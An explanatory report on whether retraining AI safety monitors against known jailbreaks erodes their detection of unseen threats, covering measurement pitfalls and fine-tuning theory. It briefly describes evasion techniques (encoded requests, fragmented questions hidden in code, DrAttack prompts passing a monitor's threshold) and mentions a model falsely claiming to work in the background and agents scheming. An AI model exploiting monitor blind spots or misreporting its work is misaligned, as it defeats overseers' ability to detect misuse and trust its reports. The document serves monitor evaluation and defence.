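# Does adapting a safety monitor to known threats weaken it against unknown ones?

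## What it would mean for a monitor to get worse at unknown threats

A safety monitor is a classifier that flags attacks on an AI system or misbehaviour by it. Companies that run large language models use monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what its safety training forbids. When a new jailbreak gets past a monitor, the developer can adapt the monitor by collecting examples of the jailbreak and changing the monitor to catch them. Adaptation is meant to improve detection of threats like those in the examples. It is harder to tell how it affects detection of attacks and misbehaviour that the examples did not cover.

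Adaptation has weakened a monitor against unknown threats only if the monitor now does worse on them than it did before the developer adapted it. Doing worse on unknown threats than on known ones doesn't show this, because the monitor may have done no better on unknown threats before.

### How monitors work and how developers change them

Most monitors give each prompt, reply or conversation a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A flag may block the reply, send the conversation to a human reviewer or trigger a slower, more accurate monitor. The main kinds of monitor differ in how they produce the score.

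A guard model is a language model, separate from the one it protects, that reads prompts or replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built guard models at Anthropic by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights of a pretrained network. They listed permitted kinds of content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. They then had a language model generate examples of each kind and trained the guard models on those examples.

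A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, rather than text. These activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt. Developers train the probe on them while keeping the model frozen. The probe needs little extra computation, since the protected model has already done nearly all of the computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes both linear and more elaborate probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks.

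The third option is to prompt a general-purpose model to judge whether a conversation is harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has Claude judge its own conversations by appending a short instruction after each reply that asks for a safety assessment. Developers also combine different kinds of monitor. Kramár and colleagues use a probe to classify the clear cases and send the uncertain ones, under 10% of the total, to a prompted Gemini model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) screens every exchange with a linear probe and passes the suspicious ones to a fine-tuned guard model working together with a probe.

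Methods of adapting a monitor differ in how much of it they can change. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A developer can also retrain only the last few layers, or train a new probe on the network's frozen activations. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared several methods, including two that require no training. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to filter out a new jailbreak. In the other, the guard model's prompt included the five known attacks most similar to the input. They also fine-tuned a guard model, and trained a simple classifier on the output of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers.

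"Changing the rules" can mean retraining a monitor or rewriting the policy it reads. When Anthropic's developers edit their list of restricted content, they generate new data and retrain. The monitor in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reads a written policy each time it runs, so a developer can adapt it by rewriting the policy, without changing any weights. Developers still retrain monitors, partly because OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform the policy-reading model. The choice matters for unknown threats because feature distortion, one suspected cause of worse performance on them, can occur only when training changes the network's features.

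### What counts as unknown

An unknown threat is one whose kind was not represented in the data used to adapt the monitor. Whether a threat is unknown therefore depends on the monitor and the date. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) proposed *BELLS*, a set of tests for monitors that separates established failures, emerging failures, and failures in new types of system, such as AI agents. They expected some emerging failures to become established over time.

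Unknown threats also vary in how much they differ from anything in the adaptation data. Variants of a known technique differ least. For example, Peng and colleagues adapted monitors to harmful requests written in a Caesar cipher or in ASCII codes, then tested them on requests in Morse code. A new technique differs more, even when the harm is familiar, as in the attacks Cunningham and colleagues describe. The attackers split a harmful question into fragments, scattered them through the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble them.

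A new category of harm reverses this. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose authors run a guard model for the security company Sangfor, distinguishes threats that are new in form from threats that are new in content. Requests for help with gambling were new in content. They read like ordinary text, with no surface sign of an attack, and the paper reports that such gaps are discovered mainly through customers.

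The model itself may also misbehave, sometimes with no attacker involved. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes ChatGPT promising a user that it would keep working in the background, quoting delivery times, and later admitting that it could not do the work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to it. A detector trained on one kind of misbehaviour can sometimes detect another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on a dataset of falsehoods also detected scheming by AI agents in two test environments.

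A monitor could improve on one of these grades and get worse on another, so they should not be treated as a single scale. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which reports tests from early 2025, varied the harmfulness of a question separately from whether a jailbreak disguised it. Some specialised monitors flagged anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often let through a plain question about how to build a bomb. More training on templates might well make such a monitor better at new templates and worse at new harms, and an average over all unknown threats could hide the decline.

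Unknown threats also differ in origin. Some arise through drift, when the traffic changes for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and a user can send a long prompt by pasting in a large codebase, without trying to evade the probe. Attackers choose other threats because the monitor misses them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that persistent threat actors continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get round them.

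Choosing test attacks because they beat one version of a monitor can bias a comparison between versions. Suppose testers try hundreds of prompts against the old monitor and keep only those that get through. The old monitor's detection rate on those prompts is zero by construction, so an adapted version can only match it or look better. If they search against the adapted version instead, the bias favors the old one. A fair comparison needs attacks collected without using either version, or attackers who get equal time against each.

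### Erosion and the generalisation gap

A monitor's performance at a given threshold is described by its detection rate, the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless ones it flags. If it flags 80 of 100 harmful conversations and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

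Write D for a detection rate. Erosion is the fall in detection of unknown threats that adaptation causes:

E = D_unknown(before) − D_unknown(after)

The generalisation gap is the difference between the adapted monitor's detection of known threats and its detection of unknown ones:

G = D_known(after) − D_unknown(after)

All of these detection rates must be measured at the same false-positive rate. E is positive if the monitor got worse at unknown threats and negative if it got better.

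An invented example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Before adaptation, a monitor catches 60% of the threats its developer will adapt it to and 50% of a held-out set of threats, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The table gives three possible results of adaptation.

| | Known threats caught | Unknown threats caught | False-positive rate | Known minus unknown | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
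| Before adaptation | 60% | 50% | 5% | 10 points | – |
| Monitor A | 95% | 55% | 5% | 40 points | −5 points |
| Monitor B | 95% | 40% | 5% | 55 points | 10 points |
| Monitor C | 95% | 40% | 1% | 55 points | not measured |

Monitor A has a wide generalisation gap but no erosion. It misses almost half of the unknown threats, which may be a serious problem for anyone who relies on it, but it missed slightly more before adaptation. Monitor B shows erosion because it catches 10 fewer of every 100 unknown threats than its predecessor did.

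A wider gap between performance on known and unknown threats also doesn't show that a monitor got worse at unknown ones, because a large gain on known threats widens the gap by itself. The change in the gap equals the gain on known threats plus the erosion on unknown ones. The gap grew by 35 − 5 = 30 points for Monitor A, which improved by 5 points on unknown threats, and by 35 + 10 = 45 points for Monitor B, which got worse by 10.

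G is also an unreliable sign of harm because it compares two different sets of threats, so it includes any difference in difficulty between them. The original monitor already had a difference of 10 points between the two sets before the developer adapted it to either, because the held-back threats were harder to catch. E avoids this problem because it compares results on the same set.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models' accuracy on public benchmark prompts with their accuracy on 145 new prompts written for the study. Every model did worse on the new prompts. Accuracy fell by 6.5 points for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and by 40.7 points, from 64.8% to 24.1%, for Nemotron-Safety-8B. The paper describes this as consistent with severe overfitting to public benchmarks, which may be right, but the new prompts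 may just have been harder. The results show a gap between performance on public and new prompts. Because the study tested only one version of each model, they don't show whether adapting a model to known threats made it worse at detecting unknown ones.

### Why the false-positive rates must match

Monitor C catches the same number of threats as Monitor B, but this doesn't show the same erosion, because Monitor C's false-positive rate fell from 5% to 1%. The developer made it flag traffic much less readily, and that change reduces the number of threats a monitor catches even if it has become no worse at telling them from harmless traffic.

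The table does not show what the original monitor would have caught at 1%. If it would have caught 30% of unknown threats, adaptation improved detection by 10 points. If it would have caught 45%, adaptation reduced detection by 5 points. The table is consistent with both and establishes little more than an upper limit on erosion. The original monitor cannot have caught more than 50% at the stricter setting, so erosion at that setting cannot exceed 10 points. Comparing monitors at different settings can just as easily hide erosion, when a monitor appears to hold steady on unknown threats only because it now flags more of everything.

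Changing a monitor's threshold can greatly change its detection rate. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested a monitor on 60 prompts built with DrAttack, a jailbreak method that was not in the monitor's training data. The monitor caught none of them at its default threshold of 0.25 and all 60 at 0.03. Only the threshold changed, so 0% and 100% are both accurate detection rates for this attack, and neither is informative without the share of harmless prompts flagged at the same threshold.

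The false-positive rate has to be small in practice. At a rate of 1%, a monitor on a service that handles a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. When Cunningham and colleagues compared guard models, they set each one to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Testing for erosion at a 5% rate might reveal little about a monitor that will run at 0.1%.

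When the false-positive rate is held fixed, a monitor can also get worse at detecting unknown threats without any retraining. Suppose a developer leaves a guard model untouched and adds a list of text patterns that catch a new jailbreak. The combined monitor flags everything it flagged before and more, so at first its detection of unknown threats cannot fall. But the patterns also match some harmless prompts, raising the false-positive rate from, say, 1% to 1.2%. To get back to 1%, the developer raises the guard model's threshold. Unknown threats that scored just above the old threshold may now pass, even though the model's weights, and therefore the features it has learned, have not changed.

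### AUROC and F1

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC, a single score that is not tied to one false-positive rate. AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three harmful prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and two harmless ones score 5 and 1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful–harmless pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83.

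If the monitor flags scores of 6 or more, it catches two of the three harmful prompts and flags neither harmless one. Adding 2 points to every score doesn't change their order, so AUROC is still 0.83, but the same threshold now catches all three harmful prompts and flags one of the two harmless ones.

Real monitors can shift in this way. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probes and their thresholds, and then updated the language model. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. The study changed the model rather than the monitor, so it doesn't test adaptation, but an adapted monitor's error rate at a fixed threshold could likewise change sharply while its AUROC barely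 moves. AUROC also covers every possible threshold, including many that no developer would use, so a loss at strict thresholds may have little effect on it.

F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the monitor that flagged 80 of 100 harmful conversations and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones, 80 of 90 flags were correct, and its F1 is 84. If the same 100 harmful conversations were mixed with 100,000 harmless ones, the unchanged monitor would raise 1,000 false alarms at the same 1% false-positive rate, and its F1 would drop to 14. Sheahan used F1 to compare models as judges of misbehaviour, on a test set that deliberately contained more problem cases than real traffic does. That is reasonable for ranking judges on one test set, but comparing F1 scores from test sets with different proportions of harmful cases does not show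 whether a monitor got better or worse.

### A test that would answer the question

To test whether adaptation weakens a monitor against unknown threats, researchers would adapt it to some threats and withhold others. They would measure how well it detects the withheld threats before and after the adaptation, with both versions set to the same false-positive rate.

Testing a monitor on unknown threats requires withholding whole kinds of threat from its training. If a monitor is trained on 900 Caesar-cipher prompts and tested on another 100, the test covers a known threat, even though every test prompt is new. With a guard model, the underlying language model's original training data may also have included descriptions of a "withheld" technique. That would inflate the detection rate both before and after adaptation, so it would distort a comparison of the two versions less than it would distort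 a single score.

The labels also need to be somewhat independent of the monitors. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is properly stated, but it excludes misuse that the stronger classifier misses, which may be what matters most for unknown threats.

Matching the false-positive rates takes fairly little work. Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts after each model update and reset the threshold, which brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase and needed no new labels. Choosing the harmless prompts takes more care. Peng and colleagues reset their fine-tuned guard model's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, as a fair comparison requires, but they used WildChat both as harmless training data and to measure refusals.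 They note that fine-tuning may have fitted the guard to WildChat specifically. A monitor that has learned to pass WildChat prompts can keep the same refusal rate on them with a lower threshold, and may then flag more harmless prompts from other sources. Setting the threshold on harmless data that was not used in the adaptation avoids this problem.

Comparing one monitor before and after adaptation is probably not enough, because chance differences between training runs can be larger than the effect. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors on whole families of attack left out of training, with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate. One neural network caught 88.2% of the traffic from an unseen botnet in one training run and 0.0% in each of the other four. Intrusion detectors are not safety monitors, but Kramár and colleagues also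 found large differences between probes that started training from different random values. With variation that large, Monitor B's loss of 10 points could be chance. Researchers would have to adapt several copies of the monitor and report the spread of results before calling the loss erosion.

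## The theory of how fine-tuning distorts learned features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the main theoretical reason to expect that adapting a monitor to known threats weakens it against unknown ones, although the paper studies neural networks in general, not monitors. It compares two ways to adapt a pretrained network to a new task. A network's last layer, called the head, turns the features computed by earlier layers into an answer. Linear probing trains only the head and leaves the earlier layers unchanged, while fine-tuning trains all the layers.

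"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" proves that, in a simplified network with good pretrained features, fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on inputs far from the training data. Fine-tuning distorts the features by changing them for inputs similar to the training data but not for other inputs, so the resulting head does not fit both.

### A network with two linear layers

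The simplified network computes f(x) = vᵀBx. The input x is a list of d numbers, the matrix B turns it into k features, and the head v takes a weighted sum of the features. A single layer could compute the same functions, since the whole network amounts to one weighted sum of the inputs. With two layers, however, gradient descent can correct an error by changing v, B or both, and how much it changes each affects the network's output on inputs that the training data don't cover.

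The analysis assumes that an ideal pair v⋆ and B⋆ gives the correct answer for every input, and that pretraining has found a matrix B₀ close to B⋆. It also assumes that the training inputs span only m of the d dimensions, where m is less than d − k. Kumar and colleagues give the example of d = 10,000, k = 100 and m = 5,000. Test inputs can point in any direction, including the thousands that never occur in training.

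Gradient descent on the squared error changes B in proportion to

2v(Y − XBᵀv)ᵀX

where each row of X is a training input and Y lists the correct answers. The bracket holds the network's current errors. Because the expression ends in X, every change to B is a combination of training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to all of them, then Xu = 0, and the features Bu stay exactly as pretraining left them. The head has no such protection. It changes during training, and it applies to every input.

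### A worked example

A network with two inputs and one feature is enough to show the effect. The correct answer is y = x₁ + x₂, and the network computes f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where B = (b₁, b₂) is the feature and v is the head. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, B = (1, 1), and the head starts at v = 0. The only fine-tuning example is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, with correct answer 1.

Linear probing keeps B at (1, 1), so v has to reach 1. The network then computes x₁ + x₂, which is also exactly right for x₂, an input it never saw in training.

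Fine-tuning moves v and b₁ at once. Write r = 1 − vb₁ for the remaining error. Then v grows at the rate 2rb₁ and b₁ at the rate 2rv, while b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is zero in the training data. It follows that v² and b₁² both grow at the rate 4rvb₁, so the difference between them never changes:

v² − b₁² = 0² − 1² = −1

Training stops when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v² = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The final values are v ≈ 0.786 and b₁ ≈ 1.272. The head v stops short of 1 because b₁ has grown enough to make up the difference on the training example. Because b₂ has not grown, the network outputs 0.786 for x₂ = 1, where the correct answer is 1.

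Stopping early would make this worse. The head rises steadily from 0 to 0.786, so the output for x₂ is lower at every earlier moment.

If fine-tuning starts instead from the probed head, v = 1, the error r is already zero, so neither layer changes and the output for x₂ stays correct.

Fine-tuning can also do better than linear probing. Suppose pretraining had put too much weight on x₂ and produced B = (1, 2). Linear probing still ends at v = 1 and outputs 2 for x₂. Fine-tuning ends at the same v ≈ 0.786 as before and outputs 1.57, which is closer to the correct value of 1.

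| Pretrained B | Method | Final v | Final b₁ | Output for x₁ = 1 | Output for x₂ = 1 (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 0.786 |
| (1, 1) | Fine-tuning from v = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 1.57 |

But fine-tuning doesn't always do better when the pretrained features are poor. It did better here because the head came out too small and the weight on x₂ was too large, so the two errors partly cancelled. With B = (1, 0.5), both are too small and the errors add up. Fine-tuning then outputs 0.39 for x₂, while probing outputs 0.5. In this example, fine-tuning does better only if the pretrained weight on x₂ is above about 1.12.

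### The theorem and its conditions

The general theorem gives a lower bound on the error of fine-tuning:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

L_ood is the mean squared error on the out-of-distribution test data, and w⋆ is the ideal weighted sum of the inputs. The other symbols correspond to the theorem's conditions:

- ε measures how far the pretrained features are from the ideal ones. If it is large, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.
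- σ_min(Σ) is positive if the test inputs vary in every direction, including those missing from the training data. This is what Kumar and colleagues mean by a large shift.
- θ is the largest angle between the directions the pretrained features depend on and the directions missing from the training data. Its cosine must be above zero.
- φ measures how far the head starts from the ideal head. It is usually large when the head starts at zero or at random values, which is standard practice when a developer adds a new head.

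The bound is somewhat loose. The theorem requires B to have length one, so the worked example must start from B ≈ (0.71, 0.71). If test inputs vary equally in both directions (Σ is the identity matrix), the theorem guarantees a root-mean-square error of at least 0.24, and the actual error after training is 0.375.

The bound holds throughout training, so fine-tuning can't avoid it by stopping early. The features never change in the missing directions, so the network does well there only if its head comes close to the ideal head. But v and B change together, as v and b₁ did above. By the time the head has moved that far, the features of the training inputs have also changed a great deal, and the network is wrong on those inputs instead. Kumar and colleagues tested this on real image classifiers. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning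 averaged 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for probing.

Early stopping can help when the features are poor. With B = (1, 2), the output for x₂ passes through 1 when v reaches 0.5, although the output for x₁ is then only 0.56.

A second theorem shows that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing shrinks toward zero relative to that of fine-tuning. On new inputs from the training distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are even slightly wrong, because it can correct them and probing can't. A developer who tests only on known threats would therefore tend to prefer fine-tuning.

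The theorem guarantees errors in at least some of the missing directions. Kumar and colleagues conjectured that fine-tuning causes errors in all of them, but they did not prove it.

### Training the head first

The dependence on φ suggests a remedy, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT. The developer first trains a linear probe, then fine-tunes the whole network with the probe as its initial head. Because this head already fits the task fairly well, little error remains to be corrected, and the features should change little.

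The proof by Kumar and colleagues covers only perfect pretrained features. With such features, neither LP-FT nor the probe alone has any out-of-distribution error, so the fine-tuning stage adds nothing. LP-FT is useful when the features are good but need some adjustment, and Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on its error in that case.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, looked for the mechanism in language models using the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network as linear in its weights near the starting point. Their analysis reproduces the result that features in the missing directions do not change when the feature layer is linear. It also gives a second reason why LP-FT protects features. A small training step changes the features in proportion to the size of the head, but the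 output in proportion to the square of that size. With a head ten times as large, the same correction to the output therefore needs only a tenth of the change in the features.

Probing makes heads much larger. When Tomihari and Sato trained a probe on RoBERTa, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the head's size rose from 0.78 to 31. Large heads make a classifier overconfident, but dividing its outputs by a constant largely fixes that. In a monitor with two classes, this division doesn't change the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect detection at a matched false-positive rate. The approximation covers a single pass of training and may describe longer training poorly.

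LP-FT offers less protection if the new task needs a feature that the network lacks. If the pretrained B were (0, 1), for example, no value of v could make a probe respond to x₁. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses this situation in a nonlinear network. Pretraining has found all but one of the features that the correct answer depends on, and fine-tuning has to learn the last one. A probe can't learn that feature, so it compensates by giving the old features the wrong weights. When full fine-tuning begins, those weights have to change again, and the old features change with them.

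In their simulation, with 20 old features and 4,000 training examples, LP-FT damaged the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. They measured the damage by fitting a fresh head to the original task and checking its error. Training the feature layer much more slowly than the head let the model learn the new feature while leaving the old ones almost intact. Penalising changes to the feature weights also worked.

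Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite on Living-17, a set of animal photographs. There, LP-FT did better than either a higher learning rate for the head or an explicit penalty, perhaps because classifying the photographs required no new feature. A developer adapting a monitor to an unfamiliar jailbreak may not know in advance whether detecting it requires one.

### Applying the theorem to monitors

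In a monitor, x₁ stands for attacks the developer has observed and x₂ for attacks the developer has not. B is the underlying language model, which may already have useful features for both, and v is the head, the layer that turns those features into a score. Fine-tuning on observed attacks raises their scores partly by changing the features specific to them, while unobserved attacks benefit only from the improvement in the head. This could be how retraining gives a monitor a blind spot, but real monitors depart from the theorem's assumptions in several ways.

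The head often starts from trained weights rather than at zero or at random. A guard model that answers by writing a word such as "unsafe" keeps the language model's output layer, and a developer who updates a guard every month starts from last month's version. In both cases φ may be small and the lower bound may guarantee nothing. But a small φ doesn't make fine-tuning safe, because if the monitor misses a new attack, fine-tuning will correct the error by changing both layers.

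Real monitors are also nonlinear, so training on one input can change the features of any other. Kumar and colleagues measured this on Living-17, where they trained a classifier on photographs of some species, such as black bears, and tested it on others, such as polar bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of the familiar kinds of image by 0.0188 on average and those of the unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved more, as the theory predicts. But in the linear model, features in the missing directions don't move at all, while the unfamiliar images' features moved 89% as far as the familiar ones'. Some of that movement could help on unfamiliar inputs by carrying over what the network learned from the training images.

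Developers train monitors on thousands of varied examples, often including harmless prompts and older attacks, so the training data cover many more directions than the single one in the worked example. But if we treat a deep network as linear in its weights, the input dimension d becomes the number of weights, which is far larger than the number of training examples, so some directions always remain uncovered. These directions matter to the extent that an unobserved attack depends on them.

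Most unobserved attacks probably overlap with observed ones. For instance, the Morse-code prompts that Peng and colleagues held out encode a request, as do the Caesar-cipher prompts they trained on. For an attack with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.6, the fine-tuned network in the worked example outputs 1.27 instead of the correct 1.4. That is a shortfall of 9%, compared with 21% for an attack that lies entirely along x₂.

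The most important difference is that the theorem compares a fine-tuned network with a probed one, whereas erosion means a monitor has become worse than its own earlier version. In the worked example, the network before training had v = 0 and output 0 for every input. Fine-tuning raised the output for x₂ to 0.786, which was worse than probing would have done but not worse than before training.

The same mechanism can nonetheless produce erosion, as another invented case shows. Suppose a monitor already in service has B = (1, 1) and v = 0.5, so it scores either kind of attack at 0.5. The harmless prompts that most resemble attacks have x₁ = 0.9 and score 0.45. A threshold of 0.48 catches both attacks and lets the harmless prompts through. The developer then fine-tunes on the observed attacks:

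| | Observed attack (x₁ = 1) | Unobserved attack (x₂ = 1) | Borderline harmless prompt (x₁ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| After linear probing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

After fine-tuning, any threshold that lets the harmless prompts through misses the unobserved attack, which the monitor previously caught at the same false-positive rate. Yet the monitor's squared error on that attack fell from 0.25 to 0.03, an improvement by the theorem's measure. Linear probing doubled every score and kept their order, so detection did not change.

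This depends on where the borderline harmless prompts lie. If they had x₂ = 0.9 instead, they would score 0.75 after fine-tuning, and a threshold of 0.8 would still catch both attacks. With a single feature, probing can only rescale the scores, but with many features it also changes their order, so it isn't always as harmless as in this example.

### How good the pretrained features are

Kumar and colleagues expected the gap between fine-tuning and probing to grow as pretraining improved. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned successive versions of OLMo-1B, a small open language model, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) scored up to 3% lower after fine-tuning than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before.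 In smaller models, random weight changes of a fixed size did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Fine-tuned versions of a model with 7 billion weights did not get worse with more pretraining, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

The relative size of the weights in the two layers also matters. In the worked example, B = (2, 2) carries the same information as B = (1, 1), but the head only has to reach 0.5, so the features change less during fine-tuning. Starting from v = 0, the fine-tuned model outputs 0.97 for x₂ rather than 0.786. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies this balance in a different kind of linear network. It finds that starting pretraining with smaller weights in the earlier layers lets fine-tuning both reuse and refine features, which helps when the new task needs only some of the pretrained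 ones. This result does not conflict with that of Kumar and colleagues, because it concerns error on the new task itself, and the same change in features may help on known threats and hurt on unknown ones.

Even extensive pretraining may not have produced the features needed to detect a particular threat. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) reports that when pretraining has strongly shaped a network around its original task, fine-tuning needs few examples only if the new task overlaps substantially with the feature learned in pretraining. How useful a monitor's features are therefore depends on the threat as well as on the language model. The same features could work well for disguised requests and poorly for a new category of harm.

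### Forgetting

Research on forgetting comes closer to the before-and-after question because it studies how much a model loses on one task when it trains on another. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in one country and then shipped to the next. They analyse a model with a single linear layer and assume that one set of weights could solve every task perfectly.

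Under that assumption, training on a new task never moves the model further from those ideal weights, so the squared error averaged equally over all input directions can't rise. The error on a particular earlier task still can. With two tasks, the model forgets nothing if their inputs lie in the same directions or in orthogonal ones. After one round of training on each task, forgetting is worst when the directions are 45 degrees apart.

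This theory and the worked example give different answers about which unknown threats are most at risk. In the two-layer network, fine-tuning did the most damage to detection of the attack orthogonal to the training data. In the single-layer model, it does not affect detection of an orthogonal attack, because changing the weight on x₁ leaves the weight on x₂ unchanged. The results differ because all inputs share the head in the two-layer network. A linear probe that a developer updates from its old weights resembles the single-layer model, with the frozen activations as its inputs. For such a probe, the theory predicts the most harm to detection of threats whose activations partly overlap with those of the new attack. However, the theory assumes squared error and training until the new examples fit perfectly, and many probes meet neither condition.

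Forgetting also differs somewhat from erosion. Forgetting affects a task the model was trained on, such as detecting last year's jailbreaks when this year's adaptation data leave them out. These results apply to an attack that no training data covered only to the extent that the monitor detects it with the same features it uses for the earlier task.

### Whether LoRA avoids the problem

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, but the matrices it adds still change the network's features. Tomihari and Sato showed that, in a network with linear features and over a short period of training, LoRA follows nearly the same pattern as full fine-tuning, except that the part of the update that comes from changing features differs by a constant factor. On this account, LoRA can reduce distortion by changing features less, but not by changing them in a safer direction.

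Other analyses are more favourable. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives conditions under which full fine-tuning can catastrophically forget the original task, while LoRA can learn the new task and keep the old one. The new task must need only a low-rank change (a change in a few directions), and the original task must depend on many directions. The analysis treats full fine-tuning as any solution that minimises error on the new task, whereas Kumar and colleagues followed the path from the pretrained weights. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) attributes the reduced forgetting to an implicit penalty in LoRA training that favours changes confined to a few directions.

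Changing only those few directions can still cause forgetting. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for a two-layer nonlinear network that learns one task with full training and then a second with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. LoRA caused less forgetting only if the switch to the second task came before the network's units had specialised in individual features of the first. After that, it caused as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Raising the rank of the added matrices kept increasing forgetting, but it helped on the second task only until the rank matched the number of features that task required.

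Before the units specialised, forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar, much as in the single-layer model. Marchetta and colleagues gave each task its own head and froze the first one, so their theory doesn't cover a shared head like the one that lowered the output for x₂ in the worked example. They reduced forgetting substantially by freezing the units that mattered most to the first task. A developer could protect the features used to detect known threats the same way, but can't identify the features that unknown threats will require.

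Developers also adapt monitors many times, and LoRA may do worse than full fine-tuning over repeated rounds. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the weights of language models after both kinds of training. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when the two did equally well on the new task. But it added strong new directions to the weight matrices, unlike any in the pretrained model, and shrinking these directions afterwards undid much of the forgetting with little loss on the new task. Over several tasks trained in sequence, the new directions accumulated, and LoRA tended to forget more of the earlier tasks than full fine-tuning did. A developer who trains a LoRA update for each new jailbreak, on top of the previous updates, is following much the same process.

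## Experiments on linear probing and fine-tuning in general classifiers

According to the theory, fine-tuning should do worse than linear probing when the pretrained features are good and the test inputs differ greatly from the training data. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of image sources, training each classifier on images from one source and testing it on images of the same categories from the other. On new images from the training source, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and linear probing 83%. On images from the other source, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%.

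### Ten changes of image source

Probing did better in eight of the ten tests, but by very different amounts:

| Training images | Test images | Fine-tuning | Probing | Probing's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 24.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and the like) | 52.4% | 70.6% | 18.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled an earlier network) | 27.8% | 45.7% | 17.9 |
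| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% | 5.9 |
| Satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 4.6 |
| Living-17, some species | Living-17, other species | 77.8% | 82.2% | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, a similar set of photographs | 82.4% | 85.1% | 2.7 |
| Entity-30, some kinds of object | Entity-30, other kinds | 60.7% | 63.2% | 2.5 |
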